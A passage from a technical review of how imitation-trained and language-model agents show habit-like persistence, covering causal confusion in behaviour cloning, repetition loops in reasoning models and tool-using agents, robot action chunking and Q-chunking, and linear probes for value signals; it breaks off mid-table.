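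Other groups disagree about both the problem and how to fix it. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that recent policies often miss real connections between past and future actions, which is the opposite of copying. It proposes training the network to predict its past actions too. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this does not always help, and that some of the benefit comes from freezing the part of the network that processes images. In Sobol Mark and colleagues' experiments, freezing that part made the results worse.

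If a policy can no longer copy one input, it may rely on another. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command, and when the developers withheld the command, it relied on its measured velocity instead. Inertia can also have causes other than copying. *MOON* (2026) studied policies that navigate by written directions and tend to stay on a wrong course after a mistake. Most of the harm remained when the experimenters replaced the stored images with noise or repeats of the current view, so the content of the history can't have been the main cause.

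A driving model can easily come to rely too much on the car's own motion. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, argue that many systems "drive by inertia" because their designs mix this information into their representation of the scene early. Ordinary test scores can hide the fault because, as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes, a system can score competitively from its own motion and navigation commands alone. Some developers hide the car's motion during part of training. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) lists this among several remedies that require retraining the planner.

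Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation and prove that more data can't remove one version of it. They wanted a small network to learn corrections to a large robot policy from the moments when a human operator takes over. The network's training target is the operator's action minus the policy's action. They withhold the policy's action from the network's inputs because the network could otherwise cancel it exactly, and its task would become cloning the operator from scratch.

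### Moves and values in chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, directly compare cloning with stored values. They had the chess program Stockfish analyse positions from human games, then trained 9-million-parameter networks of the same design on different parts of its analysis. One learned to predict Stockfish's best move, which is behaviour cloning. Another learned to predict the chance of winning after each legal move and played the move with the highest prediction, and neither network searched ahead.

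| | Predicts values | Predicts the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 83.3% | 65.7% |
| Chose Stockfish's best move | 63.0% | 56.7% |
| Agreement with Stockfish's ranking of all moves (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.259 | 0.116 |
| Elo lead, same number of games | 492 | – |
| Elo lead, same number of examples | 252 | – |

A position has one best move but about 30 legal ones, so the same games yield about 30 times as many values as best moves. This extra data accounts for roughly half of the value-trained network's lead over the clone in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the clone's training data, which contain no information about moves other than the best one. They suspect that cloning Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

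The networks would also differ in how easily they could be adapted if the goal changed to losing. Without modification, both would keep playing to win. A developer could make the value network lose by having it choose the move with the lowest value. Choosing the clone's least probable move would work badly, because its training lowered the probability of every move except the best without regard to how bad each one was.

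Even the value network has the weakness of any cached value. It scores both a certain draw and an evenly balanced game as 50%, so if draws became as bad as losses, that score could not be used to identify which moves had lost their value.

These values came from Stockfish's search rather than from the network's own wins and losses, so the experiment compares what the two kinds of policy store but does not test how an agent would come to store it.

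### Training on filtered outputs

A developer can bring reward back into cloning by training a network only on its own successful outputs, using the ordinary cross-entropy update. The action prediction error is then multiplied by 1 for successful outputs and 0 for the rest, whereas in plain cloning the multiplier is always 1. If the network produces fresh outputs after each update, this is policy-gradient training with a reward of 1 or 0.

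At the junction, a filter that keeps only trips ending in juice will teach the network to turn left. A filter that keeps every trip ending in a drink will teach it nothing on average, because both turns pass. The network learns which actions passed the filter, but not how good they were.

Now suppose the juice spoils and the filter keeps only trips that end in water. Left turns then neither strengthen nor weaken the tendency to turn left, so the network changes only when it happens to turn right. If the probability of turning left starts at 0.99, it would take about 540 trips on average to fall to 0.5. If the developer reuses trips collected before the juice spoiled, the network will not change at all. In that case, the choice of training data still reflects the juice's old value.

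Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on data partly of this kind. After each change of instruction, a script moved the arm towards the new bowl and the original policy finished the task. They kept the 596 successful episodes, about 92% of them all. Plain cloning on these data raised the share of new instructions followed from 1.2% to 87.5%. The filter probably contributed little, since it rejected so few episodes. The script added cases that the original demonstrations lacked, in which the arm was heading for a different bowl from the one in the instruction. Separately training the policy to imitate its own play brought no improvement.

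### Reinforcement learning after cloning

In the mice that Greenstreet and colleagues studied, reward appeared to establish a behaviour that repetition then stabilised. Developers usually train language models in the opposite order, with pretraining first and rewards afterwards.

The cloned tendencies can survive the second stage if training penalises the policy for moving away from the pretrained model. Suppose pretraining left the network turning left with a probability of 0.99, and the developer then trains it on rewards of 0 for juice and 0.4 for water. If the penalty has a weight τ of 0.1, the rewards multiply the odds of turning right by about 55, but the best policy still turns left 64% of the time. The demonstrators' old preference persists even though the rewards are up to date and training is complete.

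Rare actions are also hard to reinforce, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that the network tries. Miłosz and colleagues started with a chess network that had learned to imitate the full distribution of moves considered by a search program, then trained it on the results of games against itself. Instead of using the usual entropy bonus, they penalised the network for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 steps, it solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%.

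Nearly all of that gain came from puzzles that the original network had almost solved. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, it ranked the correct move second. Further training moved many of these moves to first place, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. Similarly, a network cloned from demonstrators who almost never turned right might keep turning left even after a lot of training that rewards turning right. However, the chess run was short, and its penalty did not encourage moves to which the original network gave low probability, so longer training with more exploration might recover them.

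## Repetition loops in language-model output

Reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning change what a network tends to do by changing its weights. A language model can also become more likely to repeat itself while its weights are frozen, because each token it writes becomes part of the context it uses to predict the next one. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a model they trained on Wikipedia articles. Continuing a passage about a lunar crater, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again.

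Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had found similar loops in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, the result was often bland or stuck in a loop. They also found that most of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, became more probable with each repetition. These included phrases sampled at random.

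Xu and colleagues measured the effect more closely, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They put 100 copies of each into the model's context and compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. It rose even for the random strings, but it rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more likely to begin with.

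A small rise in the probability of repetition can greatly lengthen a loop. If the model repeats its sentence with probability 0.9 each time, it will produce nine more copies on average before it stops. At 0.99, the average is 99.

### Copying, training data and decoding

Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, partly explain repetition loops. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that continue a pattern by copying. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C is marked as following B. At the second B, a head in a later layer (the induction head) uses this record to find C and makes C more likely to come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these two heads are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model,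 but that the mechanism in larger models is more complex.

Copying is usually useful, since names and set phrases recur in most documents. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier work found that disabling induction heads removes most of a model's ability to learn from its context. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that loops arise when induction heads dominate the output at the expense of other heads. Induction heads are unlikely to explain every loop, however, because the survey also describes a second kind that appears early in training and needs no copying circuit. In these loops, attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

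The training data also matter. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and repetition in its output. Even a little repetition in the data may be enough to cause loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small networks on walks through a graph, in which the walker sometimes went back to the start. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only went back and forth, the network's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

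A network that predicts well should behave this way. Suppose 0.1% of walks go back every time and the rest go back with probability 0.3 each time. At the start of a walk, the best estimate of the chance of going back is 0.30. After five returns in a row, the walk has a 29% chance of being one that always goes back, and the estimate rises to 0.50. After ten, it is above 0.99. The network has correctly learned that a walk which has gone back ten times in a row will probably do so again, but it is wrong to treat its own output as evidence about what kind of walk it is in.

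The method for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities also affects looping. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so once every token of a repeated sentence is the most likely next token, the loop cannot end. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. A temperature of 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.

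Greedy decoding can cause loops even when repeating a step doesn't make it more likely to recur. In one of Pipis and colleagues' experiments, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. At one point the network had to choose among five paths and could not learn which was right, so the best it could do was divide the 0.7 equally, giving each path 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, was then the most likely single step, and under greedy decoding the network kept taking it.

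In another experiment, all five paths should have been equally likely, but the network kept favouring the same ones. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second choice was the same on 60%. The repeated first choice resembles perseveration, but previous use can't explain the repeated second choice, because greedy decoding never took that path.

### Loops in reasoning models

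Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, are especially prone to loops. Pipis and colleagues tested several on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, LoopBench, from 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The table gives the share of responses that looped.

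| Model | AIME, low temperature (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench, balanced or default sampling (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 50% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 5% |

OpenThinker3 was trained to imitate QwQ-32B but loops more often. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning, since a perfect copy would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B. They also found that smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, whereas Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size. The two groups used different problems and settings, which may explain the disagreement.

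These models date from 2025 or earlier, but developers still have to deal with the problem. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage meant to stop loops. The developers applied it to all six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

Duan and colleagues studied how loops begin. Typically, a model that had failed to find a solution kept trying the same idea in different words, and only later began to repeat itself word for word. At that point its uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. Copying exact text can explain why such a loop persists, but not why the model kept returning to the same idea beforehand.

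### Agents that repeat tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a search or a command that runs a program. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one exactly and gets the same result. On 300 programming-based tasks, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21%. When software summarised the older part of the agent's history to save space, these figures rose to 57% and 34%.

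Repetition rates vary widely with the model and how it plans. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 30–45% of cases on two sets of questions when it chose one call at a time, but in only 2% and 6% when it wrote a whole plan first and revised it only after a failure. GPT-4.1 mini repeated calls in only about 1% of cases on one of these sets with either method. Committing to a sequence in advance makes an action chunk inflexible, but here it made Gemini less repetitive.

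Some endless loops come from the program that calls the model, not from the model's tendencies. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found agent programs that call the model again after every error, with no limit on attempts.

Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act, and either kept or deleted the record of its most recent tool call. The model repeated that call 3% of the time with the record and 49% without it. Repeated sentences show the opposite pattern, since an earlier copy in the context makes another more likely. Many repeated tool calls are therefore closer to forgetting than to habit. Forgetting doesn't explain all of them, though, because in 25% of runs with summaries the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

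### What reduces looping

Raising the sampling temperature reduces looping, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. In their graph task, a network sampling at temperature 1 still took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a network that had learned the task perfectly. Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits also persisted at temperature 1.

Models can also be trained to repeat themselves less. Xu and colleagues made artificial examples by repeating sentences, then trained a model to give each copy a lower probability than the last. Chen and colleagues used loops from an agent's own runs. They paired each repeated call with the first different, non-looping action the agent took later in the same run, and trained the agent to prefer that action. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops from 57% to 6%. Training it only to imitate the later actions cut the share to 38%,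 so most of the reduction came from also making the repeated call less likely. With the preference training, the agent solved about as many tasks as before in a third of the steps, and two larger models solved about seven percentage points more of their tasks.

Intervening while the agent runs has had less effect on the underlying tendency to repeat. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, but the agent still proposed 4.8 repeats per task, compared with 5.3 without the blocker. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, had more success with reminders to coding agents that were persisting with an unproductive approach. The agents made a substantial change after 62–91% of justified reminders, depending on the model and the kind of reminder, but fixed about as many bugs overall as agents without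 reminders.

### Is this value-free repetition?

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of frequency and value on the choices of Google's Gemma 2 models. The models had to choose among ten buttons after reading a history of earlier choices and rewards. The experimenters generated the history at random, then repeated its last action up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time, and mostly chose the button with the highest reward among those in the history.

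Schmied and colleagues compare the small model to the copycat policies of behaviour cloning and suspect that pretraining causes its bias towards the frequent button. Further training on rewards reduced its choices of that button from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but the bias remained strong with many more repetitions.

The small model's choices and the repeated sentences both match an important part of Miller and colleagues' account, though not all of it. In both cases, repetition makes an action more likely regardless of its outcome. In a loop, the model also produces the repetitions itself, as their rule requires.

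The strengthening happens in the context, so it disappears when a user starts a new conversation, whereas a rat's lever-pressing habit persists from one day to the next.

The effect also doesn't depend on who produced the repetitions. Habit strength grows only when the agent itself acts, but Xu and colleagues inserted the repeated sentences, and Schmied and colleagues wrote the histories. In both cases the model responded to a pattern in its input, which can come from its own output or from another source.

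The size of the increase also differs from what the habit rule predicts. With a learning rate of 0.1, one repetition raises a strength of 0.1 by 0.09 but a strength of 0.5 by only 0.05, because a less expected action produces a larger error. Xu and colleagues found instead that the sentences that were most probable at the start gained probability fastest, so something other than a simple action prediction error must determine the increase.

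Loops in text therefore show repetition making further repetition more likely, but they are a poor example of Miller and colleagues' learning rule. They are closer to temporary perseveration, produced by a network that has learned to predict that patterns will continue. Repeated tool calls fit the rule even less well, because an earlier call in the context usually makes another less likely.

### A devaluation test inside a loop

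A repeated sentence has no separate outcome to devalue, but a tool call does. An experimenter could give an agent one tool that returns juice, worth 1.0, and another that returns water, worth 0.4, and put either 5 or 50 juice calls in its context. The experimenter would then tell the agent in a message that juice is now worthless, and record the agent's next call without returning any drink.

Any message might interrupt a loop, regardless of its content, so a second copy of the agent should get a message of the same length that doesn't change the juice's value. If the first copy calls for juice as often as the second after 50 calls, but less often after 5, the longer run has made it insensitive to devaluation. The longer run also gives the agent more evidence that the tool works. To separate that effect from the effect of repetition, a third copy could read a one-line summary of the 50 calls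 instead of the calls themselves. The experimenter should also ask separate copies which drink is worth more, in case the agent has ignored or misread the message.

No published experiment appears to have done this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists devaluation among the tests used on people, but measures whether models fully use their abilities when pursuing a goal. In Schmied and colleagues' experiment, the reward for the frequent button didn't change, so there was no devaluation.

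The closest experiment to a devaluation test is another by Chen and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. They took 150 calls that the agent later repeated and, for each one, restored the agent's history to just before it first made the call. When they added a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it, the agent made the call 74% of the time. When the note also gave the result, this fell to 29%. The call was useful only for the information it returned, so supplying that information removed most of the call's value, much as feeding a rat its fill of pellets reduces the value of getting more.

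The agent was clearly sensitive to this change, but it did not judge very precisely how useful the call was. At 80 other points, where calling again was reasonable because the result could change, the fuller note cut the rate of calls from 67% to 21%. The restored histories stopped before the first call, so the experiment cannot show whether a long run of repetitions would have made the agent less sensitive.

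## Robot policies that commit to a sequence of actions

A language model generates one token at a time, so each token can depend on all the earlier ones. Many robot policies instead choose a block of movements from a single observation of the scene, then carry out some or all of them before using a new observation. Robotics researchers call this action chunking, a term they borrowed from psychology.

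### From one observation to many actions

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) helped to popularise the technique with Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a behaviour-cloning policy for a pair of robot arms. ACT predicts the next k actions from four camera images and the arms' current joint positions. In the simplest version, the robot executes all k actions before the policy receives new observations. With k at 100 and 50 actions per second, each prediction commits the robot to two seconds of movement. The demonstrations lasted 8 to 14 seconds, so a task of that length takes four to seven predictions, compared with 400 to 700 if the policy predicted one action at a time.

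A policy can also predict more actions than it executes. The policy in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) usually predicts 16 actions, executes eight and discards the rest. The table compares three systems, including a baseline from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025).

| Policy | Actions predicted | Actions executed | Actions per second | Commitment |
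|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, simplest version | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2 s |
| Diffusion Policy, pushing a real block | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 s |
| π0.5, pausing to compute each chunk | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 s |

During a chunk, the policy doesn't use new camera images, but the robot still uses some feedback. Each of ACT's actions is a set of target joint positions, and controllers inside the motors keep correcting the arms towards those targets.

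ACT can also soften the commitment through temporal ensembling. The robot predicts a new chunk at every step, so up to k earlier predictions exist for the current moment, and it executes their weighted average. Prediction i gets the weight

wᵢ = e^(−m·i)

where i is 0 for the oldest prediction. A smaller m lets new observations take effect sooner. If k is 100 and m is 0, all predictions count equally, and one second after a change in the scene, half of them still date from before it. With m at 0.01, those old predictions carry 62% of the weight. Ensembling raised ACT's success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

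### Why commitment helps

To isolate the effect of chunk length, Zhao and colleagues switched off ensembling and trained separate policies on two simulated tasks. Average success rose from 1% when the policy predicted one action at a time to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400.

Predicting chunks of actions helps partly because demonstrations contain pauses. Suppose a person holds the arm still for 20 steps before moving on. The camera image hardly changes, so in 20 of the 21 training examples with that image, the recorded action is to stay still. A policy that predicts only the most likely next action will stay there forever. A chunk of 100 actions that starts anywhere in the pause also includes the move that ends it.

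Chunks also keep the robot to one plan when the demonstrators used several. In Chi and colleagues' block-pushing task, a robot can go around the block on either side. A policy that chooses each action separately may alternate between the two routes.

The most disputed explanation concerns compounding errors. A small error takes a cloned policy into a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it makes a larger one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple cloned policies these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. For discrete actions, such as a language model's tokens, the errors grow at most polynomially.

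Chunking can keep errors from growing, even though a robot cannot correct an error inside a chunk until the chunk ends, a limitation noted in *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the physical system may correct the error instead. In a stable system, the effect of one wrong action dies away if the later actions stay the same. If each step multiplies the error by 0.8, about 11% of it remains after ten steps. A policy that looked at every step, by contrast, might react to the error by making another. In an unstable system, errors grow. If each step multiplies the error by 1.2, it grows sixfold in ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* proves that, for unstable systems, no method limited to a fixed set of demonstrations can rule out exponential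 growth.

Because stability can vary from one moment of a task to the next, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measures it at individual states. The experimenters add an error of typical size to one action, replay the rest of the chunk unchanged and record how fast the error grows or shrinks. They repeat the measurement while letting the policy replan.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that chunking helps mainly because it makes the policy rely on older observations. The robot's errors accumulate as it acts, so older observations look more like the training data. On this view, ignoring recent observations helps the robot as long as it can predict from older ones what the demonstrator would do later. If so, a policy that chose every action from a slightly delayed image should get much of the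 same benefit without running actions in blocks.

### The cost in reactions

Suppose a gripper is 8 cm from a cup, and at each step the demonstrator closes half the remaining gap. A policy that copied the demonstrator perfectly would predict a chunk of movements of 4 cm, 2 cm, 1 cm and so on. Chi and colleagues use a similar simple system to show that predicting such a chunk requires some implicit knowledge of how each action changes the situation.

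If the cup moves 8 cm further away after the first movement, the gap becomes 12 cm. A policy that observes the cup again moves 6 cm. The chunk continues with 2 cm and 1 cm, and the gripper ends up about 8 cm short, which is the distance the cup moved. The chunk accounts for the effects of the robot's own actions but not for the cup's movement.

Liu and colleagues tested this trade-off in a one-dimensional world where the demonstrator walked forward but paused for several steps in the middle. They compared policies that executed between one and ten actions at a time. When every step forward succeeded, executing ten at a time reproduced the demonstrator's pauses exactly. When 20% of steps failed at random, executing five at a time was best, and when 40% failed, executing one at a time was best.

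They found the same pattern in a simulated block-pushing task, where they added noise to the robot's movements. The table gives success rates for one trained policy run in three ways.

| Noise | Executes each chunk | Replans after every action | Replans after every action, with Bidirectional Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

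Bidirectional Decoding samples many candidate chunks at every step. It favours those that agree with the chunk it chose one step earlier, which keeps the robot to one plan. It also favours those closer to the predictions of the fully trained policy than to those of an early, undertrained version. The robot then executes only the first action of the chosen chunk. The method roughly doubled the computing time, and when there was no noise it still did worse than executing whole chunks.

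### Planning the next chunk during the current one

Large robot policies often take longer to compute a chunk than the robot can wait between actions. With π0.5, the robot needs an action every 20 milliseconds, but the model takes about 76 milliseconds to produce a chunk. A robot can pause between chunks, which slows it down, or start computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one.

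*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains that the old chunk and the new one can both be sensible continuations of the same past, yet switching between them can make the robot jerk. If the old chunk would take the robot over an obstacle and the new one would take it under, averaging them may steer the robot into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, freezes the actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready. It then generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. On their robots the frozen part was about six actions, or 0.12 seconds. After the frozen part, the method still pulls the new chunk towards the old one, with a weight that falls with each later action. If the robot executes 25 actions between updates, the first action after the frozen part has a weight of 0.88 and the tenth has 0.19.

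The team ran 480 trials on six real tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match. Robots using real-time chunking completed their tasks at no lower a rate when 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay were added. Robots that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew, and those that used temporal ensembling shook so much at these delays that they triggered their protective stops. Real-time chunking imposes continuity between chunks only when the robot runs. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) presents a method intended to make the policy learn this continuity.

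### One stored value for a whole sequence

Cloned chunks need no stored value, but a developer can also train chunking policies on reward. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*. Their method, Q-chunking, stores one value, Q(s, c), for carrying out a chunk c of k actions from situation s. The reward prediction error becomes

δ = r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_k + γ^k · Q(s′, c′) − Q(s, c)

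where s′ is the situation after the last action and c′ is the next chunk. At the junction, suppose the turn and the press form one chunk. Its value rises to 0.1 on the first rewarded trip, whereas separate values would leave the turn at 0 until the second trip. This is still a cached value, so it would fall only gradually once the juice was worthless.

Q-chunking reached an average success rate of 86% on 25 simulated tasks. The same method with single actions reached 63%, and a version that summed rewards over several steps but stored values for single actions reached 50%. On one group of tasks, a closely related version did best with chunks of ten actions and never succeeded with chunks of 50.

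Chunking alone does not explain the improvement. Without a cloned policy to guide an existing reinforcement-learning method, adding chunks lowered its average success from 67% to 61%. *SEAR* (2026), which also trains chunking policies on reward, reports that simply adding chunks gives unsatisfactory results.

The main version of Q-chunking keeps its critic after training. It samples several chunks from a cloned policy and executes the one with the highest stored value, so the stored value directly affects the choice. But the agent can only choose among the chunks the cloned policy proposes. If the policy proposes the right-hand chunk 1% of the time and the agent samples 32 chunks per trip, the agent can choose to go right on only about 28% of trips. On the other trips it goes left because the demonstrators did, even after the critic has learned that the juice is worthless.

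Storing values for chunks can also create a new kind of error, which *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) analyses. In the junction example, the left lever fails on one trip in ten, and a light then signals that the agent must pull a chain. If the training data come from an agent that watches the light, turning left and pulling the chain always earns juice in those data, because the agent pulls the chain only when the light is on. The critic therefore gives this chunk a value of 1.0, the same as turning left and pressing the lever. An agent that committed to pulling the chain before seeing the light would get juice on only one trip in ten.

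The values are reliable if replaying the recorded actions without looking would lead to nearly the same situations as in the data. For cases where it wouldn't, Li, Park and Levine propose learning values from long chunks but acting in short ones. At the junction, such an agent could choose the turn based on the value of the whole sequence, then check the light before choosing its next action.

### How robot chunks differ from animal chunks

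In Dezfouli and Balleine's model, a rat forms a chunk when it has learned from experience that checking the situation isn't worth the time. In a robot, the developer usually sets the chunk length before training. Li, Zhou and Levine call this fixed length a limitation because the best length varies between tasks, and they suggest that future policies should find the chunk boundaries themselves.

A fixed-length chunk can end in the middle of a grasp or continue past the transition from one part of a task to the next. *When to Switch* (2026) finds that errors within a chunk concentrate at these transitions at every chunk length tested. It trains policies to predict when a transition will come and to use that prediction in generating actions, which makes longer chunks more reliable. This makes robot chunks a little more like animal ones, whose boundaries depend on the structure of the task.

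The reasons for chunking differ too. ACT takes only about 0.01 seconds to make a prediction, so it could use a new observation before every action. The reason for chunking is that it makes ACT more accurate. For larger models such as π0.5, saving time is also a reason.

Rats and robot policies differ most in what they store. A rat's practised sequence is nearly the same each time, and the rat selects it as a unit. A robot policy such as ACT computes a new list of movements from each observation, so it can produce different joint positions if a battery slot is 2 cm further left. The network has learned to generate sequences but need not store any particular one as a unit.

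Dezfouli and Balleine's simulated rat formed its chunk only after long training, but a robot with a fixed chunk length commits for just as long at the start of training as at the end. If such a robot becomes slower to respond to a change of goal with overtraining, chunk length cannot be the cause.

Chunking also doesn't determine how the robot chooses its next chunk. A policy trained by behavior cloning chooses the actions a demonstrator would probably have taken, while Q-chunking chooses by cached value. The chunking account can therefore describe how a robot carries out its actions while another account describes how it chooses them.

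### When the goal changes during a chunk

Suppose a robot at the junction starts a two-second chunk that covers the turn and the press. Half a second later, it receives a message that the juice is worthless. The robot has already computed the remaining 75 actions, so it continues for another 1.5 seconds. If such messages arrive at random moments, the robot takes an average of one second to respond, plus any time it needs to compute the next chunk.

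The robot should then turn back for the water if its policy receives the message as an input and has learned to use it at that point in the task. A policy may not have learned this. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, π0.5 usually finished the old task even when it had to choose again, so most of the persistence came from the policy's choices rather than from its chunks.

An experimenter can separate these causes by varying how many actions one trained policy executes between observations. If only chunking delays the response, the longest delay should shrink in proportion, from 2 seconds with 100 actions to 0.2 seconds with 10. If the network does not respond to the new goal, the robot will keep pursuing the old one even with a new observation before every action.

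Methods that join chunks smoothly complicate this prediction. Bidirectional Decoding favours new chunks that resemble the last one, and real-time chunking pulls part of each new chunk towards the old plan. Either method could keep the robot pursuing an old goal after the chunk that began it has ended. To check for this, the experimenter should repeat the test with the smoothing switched off.

In several experiments, researchers have moved the target while a robot was acting. In one trial, Chi and colleagues shifted the block while their robot was adjusting its position, and the robot promptly began pushing from the opposite side. They moved the block again after the robot had finished pushing and set off for its resting area. The robot turned back, corrected the block and then continued, although no demonstration had shown this. Turning back shows that the policy was not locked into its sequence,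 but not that it represented a goal, since a policy that had learned to push whenever the block was out of place would do the same.

Liu and colleagues had one robot place an object in a cup that a person was moving, and another pick up a cup that someone was pulling by a string. In the second task, Bidirectional Decoding succeeded about twice as often as any other method they tried. A robot that replans often can still fail if it keeps switching between ways of reaching the cup.

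*SwitchVLA* (2025) describes a policy designed to handle changes of instruction. The policy receives the old and new instructions and an estimate of whether the robot is touching an object. It then predicts whether to continue, reverse its recent actions or move on to the new task, and generates a matching chunk of actions. Reversing matters because a robot already holding the wrong object may have to put it back before following the new instruction.

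The trials with moving blocks and cups changed only the target's position, not the robot's task. A closer match to outcome devaluation would leave the juice in place and change its value, once before the robot started a chunk and once during it.

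## Reading value from inside trained networks

When a robot keeps reaching for an object that is no longer wanted, its movements don't show whether a stored value is driving them. An experimenter can look for that value in the activity of the robot's neural network, check whether it changes when the outcome loses its worth, and alter it to see whether the robot does something else.

### How a value probe works

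The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activity. To build one for the agent at the junction, an experimenter would freeze the network, record its activity x at each moment of many trips, and label each moment with the reward the agent went on to collect. A linear probe predicts that label as

v̂ = w · x + b

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest squared error. The experimenter then tests the probe on new trips. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average label, and negative for anything worse.

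A probe can reach a high R² by reading something that only correlates with value. If some junctions offer better drinks than others, the probe may only be identifying the junction. If reward always comes at the end, the probe may be reading elapsed time. To check for this, the experimenter can train comparison probes on task identity or elapsed time alone, or compare only moments from the same task at the same elapsed time.

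Garcin and colleagues found that a network's features can carry more information about future reward just because its input images do, so the inputs need to be compared too.

Another control is to retrain the probe with the labels shuffled between trips. If it then does better than chance on new trips, information has probably leaked from the training data into the test.

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the experimenter still has to change the signal to find out whether the network uses it. Replacing x with

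x′ = x − (c / |w|²) · w

lowers the probe's prediction by exactly c. If the agent then turns right more often, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the activity that the probe reads helps to drive the turn.

### Value-like signals in robots trained by imitation

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and other vision-language-action policies, all trained by imitation, without rewards. They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks such as pushing a plate. They labelled every moment of a failed attempt 0. In a successful attempt, they labelled the moment n steps before the end 0.99ⁿ, so the label was 0.37 with 100 steps to go and 1 at the end.

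The table gives R² for linear probes on the best layer of each network, with some simpler comparisons.

| What the probe received | New attempts at familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
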